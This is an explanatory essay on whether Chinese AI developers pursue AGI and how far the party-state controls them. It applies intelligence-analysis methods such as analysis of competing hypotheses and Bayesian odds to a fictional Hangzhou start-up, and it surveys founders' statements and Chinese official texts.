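# Mirror-imaging and blanket state-control assumptions about Chinese AI companies

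## The two assumptions and the companies they concern

Chinese companies build large AI models of the same kind as ChatGPT and Claude. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that the best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by several months or more. Foreign governments, business customers and rival laboratories therefore have to judge what these companies want and who decides what they do, and they often rely on two assumptions instead of evidence.

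Mirror-imaging means assuming that the people one studies think, want and decide as one's own side does. In the case of AI, the reasoning is usually that since American labs raise venture money and race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI able to do most intellectual work that humans can do), Chinese labs must be doing the same. The blanket state-control assumption is the belief that every Chinese company is an instrument of the party-state, whatever its ties. The party-state is the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it leads, from the centre down to districts.

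Mirror-imaging means assuming that a Chinese founder differs from a Californian founder only in nationality, while the blanket state-control assumption is that the founder is, in effect, an official. Either assumption may be right about a given company, but it is a mistake to adopt one before examining the company.

### A rival in the same race

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, gave a clear example in proposals to the White House science office. Lehane wrote that American AI was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The date matches the Chinese government's 2017 plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, but the goal of AGI is harder to find in that plan. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, describes it as an effort to put AI into manufacturing, health care and public services,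 and says that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI, though DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about it.

US officials have framed the matter similarly. In 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the House committee on China that the United States "can win the race to build powerful AI" (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025).

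Talk of a race is not mirror-imaging by itself, because two countries can compete hard for different things, and some Chinese labs may well share the American goal. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) warned that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and predicted a continuing contest instead. It also placed Chinese labs under the Party's "jurisdiction and control". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* with a list of seven assumptions that Ding considers unfounded. One is that if China's models were close to America's, China would also win at putting them to use.

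### Companies as arms of the Party

The best-known statement of the blanket assumption, a letter the State Department (2020) sent to the governing boards of American universities on 18 August 2020, is milder than its reputation. In it, Under Secretary Keith Krach urged the boards to sell their shares in companies that contribute to human rights abuses and in companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence. He also thought it prudent to sell Chinese shares generally, but he gave a financial reason: US exchanges might soon delist companies that withheld their audit papers. The closest he came to a claim about control was the phrase "notionally private corporations". Krach (2020) went much further in a television interview the same month, *Chinese Communist Party Members Embedded in Key Companies*, saying that "all these companies"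 had members of the Chinese army inside them and that "their loyalty is to the Communist Party".

Another State Department official had made a fuller argument a year earlier. In *Huawei and its Siblings, the Chinese Tech Giants*, Ford (2019) said that Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the telecoms company ZTE had no meaningful ability to refuse the Party, and that other governments must treat such firms as "the functional equivalent of state-owned enterprises". Ford did not claim that officials run these companies from day to day. The companies might not routinely help the security services, Ford said, but the Party could get that help whenever it asked. The view is still current in Washington. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee wrote in a joint report that the developers of Chinese models increasingly "answer to Beijing". Lehane's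 proposals combine both assumptions, describing DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled" two pages after the sentence about 2030.

Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School answered the Krach letter in Good Authority's *The State Department says the Chinese Communist Party controls Chinese companies* (2020). Rithmire agreed that state money is everywhere in the Chinese economy but found no evidence that it necessarily turns companies into effective agents of Beijing. For example, a state-funded firm with high-level political connections made an apparent bid for the American chipmaker Micron, which drew so much attention to Chinese purchases of chip technology that it hurt the policy it might have seemed to support.

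Ford and Rithmire are partly addressing different questions. Ford makes a claim about what the Party could force a company to do in a crisis, while Rithmire describes what companies have done so far, and both could be right. Johnson's *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* gives defenders of the blanket assumption another argument, that the Party enforces compliance through opaque channels that foreign investors and partners mostly cannot see. If so, a lack of visible orders is weak evidence that there are none, though it does not prove that hidden orders exist.

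### The companies

Five independent developers have pulled ahead of China's other AI start-ups. Most of the details below come from *Built and Owned* (2026) by WireScreen, which sells ownership data on Chinese firms.

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew in 2023 out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Its R1 model made it famous abroad in early 2025.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi chatbot. Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon, founded it in 2023.
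- Zhipu, which also goes by Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua's computer science department in 2019. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and is on the Entity List.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language and video models. Yan Junjie co-founded it in 2021, and it listed in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu.
- StepFun, also in Shanghai, dates from 2023. Its chief executive, Jiang Daxin, is a former Microsoft researcher.

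"Independent" here means only that no larger technology company runs them. Tencent has invested in all five, and state funds hold stakes in several, though the sizes of those stakes vary widely.

The incumbents were large businesses long before the current AI boom. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Airbnb's chief executive has said that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on them. ByteDance owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models. Tencent runs the WeChat messaging app, Baidu runs China's best-known search engine, and both also develop AI models. Huawei makes telecoms equipment and Ascend chips. China's AI industry increasingly depends on these chips as US export controls cut it off from the best American ones. The US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019.

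Many of these companies publish open-weight models: models whose trained parameters, the "weights", anyone can download, run and modify.

### The layers of the party-state

No single office deals with all of this. The central Party leadership, made up of Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee, sets priorities, and the whole government is subordinate to it. It can also deal with companies directly. Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that DeepSeek's Liang had a prominent seat beside Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, at Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs in February 2025.

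The State Council, China's cabinet, turns priorities into policy documents. It issued the 2017 AI plan, and the House committees cite its more recent instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Below it, three central bodies matter most to an AI company. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) drafts the five-year plans and approves large investment projects. The commerce ministry controls technology exports, so a company may need its consent to sell or move know-how abroad. The ministry and the NDRC also lead the security review of foreign investments. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is both a Party office and a government regulator, polices online content and registers chatbots before they open to the public.

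Provinces and cities also invest in AI companies, with their own money and their own aims. Lin, a former CIA analyst, counts more than thirty provincial governments that finance rival AI champions, some of them in other provinces. Anhui province's development plan gives competition with other regions as its reason for investing in AI. WireScreen's list of state bodies with money in Moonshot, a Beijing company, includes the national pension fund, the finance bureau of Shenzhen, the city government of Yangzhou and the asset office of a single district, all of which invested through funds or partnerships. Neither Shenzhen nor Yangzhou governs Beijing, so their stakes look more like investments than a means of control.

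The central and provincial governments can have opposite aims. Since 2025 the central government has campaigned against involution (*neijuan*), the Chinese term for competition so intense that it destroys profits. Provinces keep that competition going when each funds its own champion.

### Four relations between company and state

At least four things could explain why a company does something that suits the state. Suppose a fictional start-up in Hangzhou releases the weights of its new model for anyone to download.

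State direction means that the state sets a company's goal or orders it to do something it would not otherwise do. For example, a start-up might plan to keep its model closed and sell access to it, but then publish the model because a ministry official tells it to. The government, in this case, wants foreign developers to build on Chinese models.

Under state constraint, the state forbids some actions or sets conditions on them, and the company chooses among the rest. In a hypothetical case, the cyberspace regulator refuses to register a start-up's chatbot until the model stops answering certain political questions, which will take months of retraining. The company could wait or sell only to businesses, but it decides to publish the model's weights abroad and build a reputation there in the meantime.

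State support is money, computing power, contracts or favourable rules, with or without conditions. Suppose a city pays half of a start-up's computing bill, and the company can then afford to give its model away, though no city official asked it to. If the city had made the subsidy conditional on a release the company did not want, it would have been directing the company as well as supporting it.

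The remaining possibility is that the company's and the state's interests coincide. The start-up is unknown abroad, and a free download is the cheapest advertising it can get. The State Council wants Chinese models in use around the world. Both get what they want, and each would have wanted it without the other.

An outsider sees the same release in all four cases, and people who argue about real releases are in roughly the same position. The House committees call the spread of open-weight models a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital. Lin attributes it to a home market so brutal that giving models away was one of the few ways to survive, and denies that government mandates caused it. The State Council's instruction is compatible with both accounts.

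The party-state's known instruments fit fairly well under the same headings. *Can Chinese Firms Be Truly Private*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes several of them. Openings in industrial policy are a form of support, while the regulatory crackdown on internet companies that began in late 2018 was mostly constraint. Officials could direct a company through Party branches inside it or through golden shares (small state stakes, often about 1%, with special rights such as a board seat or a veto), but the presence of these channels does not show how often they are used. According to the Lowy Institute's *How the state runs business in China*, the Party does not habitually micromanage private companies, and the relationship is flexible "up to a point".

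### Who needs the distinction

Lin argues that indiscriminate use of the Entity List treats companies that respond to market competition the same as those that belong to military-civil fusion, the national policy of opening civilian technology to the armed forces. Lin thinks restrictions based on a company's actual ties would win more support from allies and give market-driven firms a reason to keep their distance from the state. Lin would measure those ties by the share of revenue from government contracts, the official posts of senior staff, and whether the company offers the state something it cannot get elsewhere. Ford's argument supports restricting every company, because if any company must comply once the Party asks, its current ties are a poor guide to how it would act in a crisis. Which companies to restrict therefore depends largely on whether the regulator is guarding against what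 they do now or what they could be compelled to do later.

The four relations carry different risks for a customer. Lehane warned that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand. That matters to a business that sends its data to DeepSeek's own service, but much less to one that runs a downloaded model on its own servers. Constraint affects both, because whatever the developer trained into the model to satisfy a censor stays in the downloaded weights. Support affects the price. The House committees, which took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding-software company Anysphere, argue that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A customer who has built a product on a cheap model will want to know whether the low price comes from efficient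 engineering or from a subsidy that could end.

Either assumption can mislead a negotiator. Analysts warn in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) that the contest between the two countries endangers everyone, while Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when the United States has a large lead. Both positions depend on what China wants. An American negotiator who assumes that China is racing towards AGI will treat a mutual slowdown as a major Chinese concession. If Chan is right about Chinese policymakers, they would give up little by agreeing to one and might care far more about access to chips. The assumption of blanket state control implies that an agreement signed by Beijing determines what every company will do. That may be largely true where the central government is ready to ban something and check compliance. Where success depends on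 thirty provinces giving up their favourite companies, the negotiator should ask who will enforce the agreement.

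## Why observers make these errors and how evidence can separate the explanations

Intelligence analysts described both mistakes decades before China had any AI companies. The best-known account is by Richards Heuer, who spent his career at the CIA. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles written for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. The articles apply other researchers' experiments in cognitive psychology to intelligence work, and Heuer concedes in the preface that psychologists may find them oversimplified.

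### Supplying a motive

Mirror-imaging occurs when analysts fill a gap in their knowledge by assuming that the other side will do what the US government, or other Americans, would do in its place. Heuer warns against this in the book's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*. In 1989 and 1990, for example, many Middle East specialists assumed that Iraq would demobilise part of its army after the long war with Iran and rebuild its economy. They also thought Baghdad would see no advantage in attacking an Arab neighbour, but Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In 1998 the US agencies failed to warn that India was about to test nuclear weapons, although the winning party had promised tests in its election campaign. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the review of that failure, spoke of an "everybody-thinks-like-us mindset".

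Knowing a country well only partly protects analysts from mirror-imaging. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay by Davis, who worked at the CIA for half a century. Davis writes that veteran analysts resent the charge of mirror-imaging, with some justice, because they spend years studying how foreign leaders talk and decide. But he says that where their knowledge runs out, they tend to fill the gap with what would make sense to an American-trained rationalist. In October 1973, CIA analysts knew that Egypt and Syria were mobilising but still judged war unlikely. They reasoned that a shrewd ruler like Egypt's Anwar Sadat would not start a war he was bound to lose, and that Egypt needed years to rebuild its air force. Sadat instead planned to counter Israeli aircraft with Soviet missiles. Davis presents this mainly as a case of confirmation bias, the habit of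 noticing what supports one's existing view, but the analysts had also assumed that Sadat shared their idea of good sense.

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Jervis described a version of this error that closely fits the AI race. He wrote that people may recognise that someone is on the opposing team and still fail to see that the other is "playing an entirely different game". If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI in factories and hospitals, Americans who see them as rivals in a race to AGI have made this mistake. But those Americans may still be right about some of the labs. Moonshot's founder studied in Pittsburgh and sells a product much like ChatGPT, and people in similar positions often want similar things. Assuming an American motive is therefore a reasonable first guess, but observers err if they look no further.

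### Supplying a single decision-maker

The blanket state-control assumption resembles the error described in Jervis's ninth hypothesis, that people see others' behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Outsiders see a finished policy but not the bargaining, misunderstandings and ignored instructions that went into it. They then construct a rational plan to explain it, even though they know no such plan would explain their own government's policies.

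Jervis describes a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s. The American and German governments were both trying to settle it while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. An observer who assumes that Beijing directed Anhui province's investments in AI may be making the same mistake.

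Heuer makes the same claim in chapter 11, *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect*, and explains it by how analysts work. They usually have a single case and scattered facts, and they judge an explanation by whether it makes a coherent story. A plan makes a more coherent story than a series of accidents and blunders. Evidence of the blunders tends to appear only years later, when governments open their files and officials write memoirs.

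The same chapter describes a related tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and one's own by circumstances, partly because people know their own circumstances much better. In Heuer's example, Soviet leaders would have seen their invasion of Afghanistan as a response to threats on their border, while Americans were inclined to attribute it to an expansionist regime. Jervis adds that people are most ready to blame inner motives when the behaviour is unwelcome. An American might therefore say that an American company gave its model away because competitors forced it to, and that a Chinese company did so because it serves the Party.

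An observer can hold both assumptions, even though they look like opposites, because mirror-imaging is about what goal China is pursuing and the blanket assumption is about who controls the companies pursuing it. A person can believe that the Party wants AGI first, since that is what an American government would want, and also that every Chinese lab is working towards it on the Party's orders. Lehane's proposals roughly follow this picture. Correcting one error can also lead to the other, since someone who learns that Chinese founders have different aims may conclude that the Party must have set them.

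### How good the support is

Of these claims, the tendency to explain others' behaviour by their character has the most experimental backing, and Heuer cites many experiments in varied settings. Laboratory experiments also support the broader point that people see what they expect. In one that Jervis describes, people needed longer to recognise playing cards with the wrong colours, such as red spades, and at first often mistook them for normal cards. In another, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. By the same logic, an export-control official and a venture investor might interpret the same start-up differently. But these experiments tested individuals judging cards, pictures and other people. Jervis warns that states are not individuals, and that psychological findings should be applied to organisations only with great care.

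Jervis relies on historical cases and two analogies to show that observers overestimate centralised direction. In labour disputes, each side tends to think that a distant headquarters controls the other, and members of the House of Representatives tend to see the opposing party as more disciplined than their own. Heuer's chapter describes no experiment on this bias. Its closest evidence comes from wartime London, where people found patterns in where German bombs fell and chose where to live accordingly, although a post-war study found the hits close to random. People evidently do see design where there is none, but this does not show that they overestimate the coordination of a one-party state, which does issue plans.

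Mirror-imaging has the weakest support of the three explanations. Heuer and Davis argue from intelligence failures, which get noticed because the analysts were wrong, and neither counts the times an analyst projected American reasoning onto a foreign leader and was right. Davis admits that anecdotes are no substitute for controlled experiments on analysts. The work of Jervis, Heuer and Davis also does not amount to three separate findings, since Heuer recommends Jervis's work to every analyst and Davis developed the essay partly in conversation with Heuer.

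Jervis also thought it was a mistake to treat such errors as irrational. Nobody can interpret facts without some theory. Churchill fitted each ambiguous Nazi action into his existing beliefs just as Chamberlain did, but Churchill's beliefs happened to be correct. So to refute Ford, or anyone else with a firm view of Chinese companies, a critic needs to find facts that are hard to reconcile with that view, not just point out that they interpret the news through it.

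### Diagnostic evidence and competing hypotheses

Facts that fit only one explanation are rarer than they seem. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break out into the Atlantic, and they took the ships' course as confirmation. But the course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, which Germany then carried out.

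Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. Heuer's example of evidence that is not diagnostic is a high temperature, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but gives very little indication of which illness it is. Jervis uses Hitler's territorial demands as an example. As long as they covered only German-speaking areas, they fitted both a wish to unite all Germans and unlimited ambition. The takeover of Czechoslovakia fitted only unlimited ambition, and it changed the appeasers' minds.

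Heuer built a procedure around this idea and described it in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH). Here is how its eight steps would apply to the fictional Hangzhou start-up that publishes its model.

1. List every plausible explanation, preferably with colleagues who see things differently. Keep any explanation that is merely unproven, including the possibility that someone is deceiving you. For the start-up, the list would include state direction, state constraint, state support and plain commercial interest.
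2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include your own assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but do not.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it fits each explanation. This is the step that reveals which items are diagnostic.
4. Reword the explanations where necessary, and move items that fit all of them to a separate list.
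5. Work down the columns, trying to disprove each explanation. The likeliest is usually the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.
6. Find the few items that carry the conclusion and ask what would happen if they were wrong or misleading. If everything turns on one report that the start-up ignored a ministry, check that report.
7. State how likely each explanation is, including those you think less likely.
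8. Say in advance what future events would change your mind.

Heuer argues that most people choose the explanation that seems right, then look for evidence that fits it. They find plenty, but do not notice that the same evidence also fits the alternatives.

### Does the method improve judgement?

There was a reasonable case for trying structured techniques such as analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Rob Johnston, an anthropologist, conducted 489 interviews for the CIA's *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005) and found that American analysts had no standard method. They commonly began from earlier analysis, which biased them towards confirming it. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, defends structured techniques because they make analysts spell out their reasoning and consider alternatives. Intelligence agencies use them widely,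 but Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that the American agencies do not systematically check whether the techniques work.

In 2000, an Air Force sergeant named Robert Folker compared a structured method of this type with less formal approaches and found that it had a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). Most later experiments have found no such advantage.

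The most direct of these, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), studied fifty working intelligence analysts in Britain. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to learn and use ACH and let the others work as they liked. A prisoner belonged to one of four fictional tribes, and every analyst had to give a probability for each tribe. They knew the size of each tribe and had twelve clues, such as the prisoner's age and languages, with the share of each tribe that matched each clue.

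Since the prisoner could belong to only one tribe, the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. They averaged 177% among the analysts using ACH and 154% among the rest. The ACH group's estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points, against 21 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH users were much better at recognising which clues were useful, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the clues' real value, compared with 0.17 in the other group.

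The experiment has weaknesses as a test of ACH. Four-fifths of the analysts who had not learned ACH drew up a similar table anyway, and most of those who had learned it ignored the instruction to count only contrary evidence. The analysts also received the four possible answers in advance, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. That help may be the main use of ACH for someone who has considered only one account of Chinese AI companies.

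Other experiments have not shown a benefit from ACH either. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 participants evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. ACH users' probabilities were no more coherent than those of other participants. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people to act as expert witnesses in a child abuse case. Participants assigned to the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the accuser's statement than those assigned to the prosecution. ACH made no significant difference to which evidence they chose or how credible they rated the statement. It would probably not remove the bias of an AI company's lobbyist either.

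Dhami and colleagues criticize ACH for ranking explanations by the evidence against them while ignoring supporting evidence and how likely each explanation was to begin with. Its results can therefore differ from those of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, especially when some explanations start out much more likely than others.

These results are a good reason not to trust the tally in step 5, but the idea of diagnostic evidence still holds because it follows from Bayes' theorem. Heuer suggested replacing the plus or minus in each cell with the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true, which is a quantity Bayes' theorem uses.

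### A worked example

Suppose an observer wants to know whether the Hangzhou start-up is state-directed or commercial. "State-directed" (D) means here that the state sets its goals, and "commercial" (C) that it pursues its own within the law. All the numbers are invented for illustration. For a piece of evidence E, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid C)}$$

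The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the company is directed, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the company is commercial. The observer starts at even odds and learns three things in turn.

| What the company does | Probability if state-directed | Probability if commercial | Ratio | Chance of state direction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
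| Releases an open-weight model | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 53% |
| Buys foreign chips against official advice | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Obeys a formal order | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 10% |

The open-weight release hardly matters, because either kind of company would probably make it. The chip purchase matters a great deal. A company whose goals the state sets would seldom ignore official advice, while a commercial one might well do so if the foreign chips were better. Almost any company obeys a formal order, so the observer learns nothing from the last item and would learn nothing from twenty more like it. (Someone who thinks the power to give such orders is enough to make a company an arm of the state is making a different argument, which these odds do not address.)

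The 10% depends heavily on one cell. If the official advice was half-hearted, and even a directed company would have ignored it a quarter of the time, the figure rises to 36%. It also depends on the observer's initial belief. An observer who started out 90% sure of state direction would end at 51% on the same evidence. An ACH tally would favour the commercial explanation for both observers because it leaves out their initial beliefs.

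The same arithmetic applies when nobody has found evidence of something, such as the hidden orders that Johnson's argument allows for. If such orders come to light only one time in ten, finding none lowers the probability that they exist from 50% to 47%. Heuer advises analysts about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether evidence would be visible if the claim were true. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, American agencies had seen no indication that India would test soon, but India had good reason to hide its preparations.

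### Where the arithmetic misleads

The formula assumes that exactly one of the two explanations is true, but a real company may seek profit with a city's money while staying within a ministry's limits. The observer could add a third explanation, a company with commercial goals that usually defers to officials on sensitive purchases. Such a company might publish its model with probability 0.7, buy the foreign chips with probability 0.2, and obey formal orders like the others. Starting with equal chances for all three, the observer would end with 8% for state direction, 66% for the freely commercial company and 26% for the deferential one. A longer list still cannot describe every mixture, and at some point it is better to ask how much the state shapes a decision than whether it does.

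The answer may also differ by issue. A company might choose its own chips but have no say in what its chatbot tells users about Party leaders. Its chip purchases would then be good evidence about purchasing but not about censorship, and an overall figure of 10% would be wrong for both. It would be safer to estimate separate odds for hardware, political content, model releases and sales abroad. A purchase in a quiet year is also weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis, which was Ford's concern.

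Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Twenty independent open-weight releases, each with a ratio of 0.8 to 0.7, would move an observer from even odds to a 94% probability of state direction. But if the company decided once to publish everything, the twenty releases are one piece of evidence, and the probability should stay at 53%. News coverage creates the same problem in the other direction. Three articles about a forbidden chip purchase should count as one piece of evidence against state direction if they all rely on the same leaked invoice.

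Even when the probability of state direction is well estimated, the right decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Jervis noted that a government may reasonably act as if another state were hostile when wrongly trusting it would do more harm than wrongly suspecting it. A defence ministry could refuse a supplier over a 10% chance of state direction, while a small business could accept the same chance when it downloads a free model to sort its invoices.

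## What founders and officials say about artificial general intelligence

The claim that China is racing to AGI implies that its companies or government want AGI, expect it within years, believe that whoever arrives first will keep a lasting advantage, and spend accordingly. Many Americans hold these beliefs together, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this combination the dominance doctrine. It rests on the idea that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, which would speed up progress and let the leading developer pull further and further ahead. Anyone who believes this has good reason to hurry, but a company or government can want AGI without believing it.

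### What the founders want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024, "Our destination is AGI", using the English acronym in a Chinese sentence. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) quotes this and similar remarks by other Chinese founders. Liang's remark is among the more credible because DeepSeek had no outside investors to impress at the time.

*DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Liang promised in at least one meeting with investors to keep developing open-source models while pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's senior managers also told potential investors that research would come before short-term commercialisation. A founder who cared only about money would more likely have promised revenue. But investors who valued the company at roughly $50 billion may have been paying for this ambition.

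In July 2026, a purported transcript of Liang's remarks at a meeting with unidentified people went viral. According to Chinese media, Liang discussed reliance on Nvidia chips and China's persistent lag behind the United States in it. Bloomberg had not verified the posts, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to its questions. DeepSeek then suspended its second funding round, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang, according to people familiar with the matter. The suspension is weak evidence that the transcript is authentic, since a fake one might have angered him just as much.

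Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has been more explicit than Liang. In early 2025, Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to cloud and AI hardware, and Wu called AGI the company's ultimate goal. His stated reason was commercial. He argued that wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so a machine able to do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry. In a September 2025 talk, Wu treated AGI as a certainty and only a starting point. He expected it to lead to a superintelligence that surpasses humans and improves itself. He also defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, so the term is not a loose translation.

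Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot after a "moonshot" mission to reach AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an April 2025 debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic, quotes him calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yang gave a keynote on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, Tsinghua University and Zhipu's summit in Beijing. The heads of Zhipu and MiniMax have also named AGI as a goal.

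Other founders disagree. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Huawei's Ren Zhengfei thinks China should concentrate on using AI for practical problems. The answer to what "Chinese AI companies" want therefore depends on which founder is asked.

Some of these statements are also advertising. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, talked about AGI in an interview shortly before the company listed its shares. American executives also have an incentive to promote their companies, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss Zhang for that reason but believe Sam Altman of OpenAI.

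### How much of a hurry they are in

There is less evidence that the founders expect AGI soon. Chan finds they do not offer the very short timelines common among American executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A senior DeepSeek researcher gave a similar warning that year, but with a timeline of ten to twenty years, and Chan describes the warning as rare.

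Some prominent Chinese researchers also doubt that being first matters much. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI, argued at AGI-Next that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly replicate it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. A company that believes this can want AGI badly and still be content for an American lab to find that path first.

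The spending figures are harder to interpret. Alibaba's commitment comes to about $17.5 billion a year, whereas Amazon spent $77.8 billion and Microsoft $75.6 billion in 2024. The four largest American cloud companies have announced a combined $650 billion for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. ChinaTalk's Skeptic concludes that Chinese investors do not really believe in AGI. But Chinese companies have less capital, and US export controls keep the best chips from them, so they would spend less even if they believed in it completely. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 and that nobody gathered them into giant clusters. This is fair evidence about the country as a whole, but weaker evidence about any one lab, which could not take over chips that belonged to somebody else.

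One of the Skeptic's arguments is also weaker now than it was in April 2025. At that time, no major Chinese AI start-up was valued above $3.3 billion, excluding DeepSeek, which had never sold shares to outsiders. In June 2026, DeepSeek raised $7 billion in a funding round.

### Where AGI appears in official texts

The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", so the term can refer to AI with human-level intelligence or to AI that handles many kinds of task.

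| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, 2017 | One mention, as a research topic: 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 ("data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories") |
| Politburo meeting, spring 2023 | Stresses the development of 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" for it |
| Xi Jinping to the Politburo, April 2025 | No mention of AGI; calls AI a 战略性技术 ("strategic technology") |
| "AI Plus" initiative, August 2025 | No mention of AGI; sets adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
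| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Calls for exploring pathways to 通用人工智能, and separately for developing 通用大模型 ("general-purpose large models") |

The 2017 mention is too brief to support firm conclusions. China's top leaders first used the term at the 2023 meeting, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic both argue that the leaders meant general-purpose AI. They rely on an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, which later explained the term by contrasting general AI with specialised AI that can do only one task.

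The article's wording is less reassuring than they suggest. In the passage Chan translates, general AI is "also known as strong AI" (强人工智能), a term that usually means AI with human-like intelligence. The author writes that it can draw inferences as a person does and solve new problems creatively. The example given is more modest, a system that combines text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task. The author seems to have had something like a better ChatGPT in mind but described it in the language of AGI. So the article does not establish whether the Politburo wanted human-level AI or something more mundane.

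The Five-Year Plan is the best evidence that Beijing now takes AGI seriously as a goal. Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan's drafters treated AGI and general-purpose large models separately. Qian's reading is persuasive because the plan calls for exploring pathways to AGI, and China already sells general-purpose models. Chan's finding that official texts seldom mean AGI in the American sense needs updating, since the article came out a month before the plan.

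Still, "explore" is a weak commitment. The sentence contains no date or budget, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, whereas the AI Plus initiative has numerical targets for adoption. The wording was not entirely new, since the city of Beijing had called for exploring new paths to AGI in 2023. Its appearance in a national document three years later shows growing interest but falls well short of a crash programme.

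### The case that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) makes the fullest argument that the Chinese state is leading a pursuit of AGI. It describes frontier research and widespread adoption as two pillars of one policy, in which adoption brings growth and political legitimacy while research opens the way to AGI. On this view, officials' emphasis on using AI in factories and hospitals does not show that Beijing is indifferent to AGI.

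That logic is sound, and some evidence supports it. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which aims to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. In April 2025 Shanghai launched an AGI programme covering robots and brain-inspired systems.

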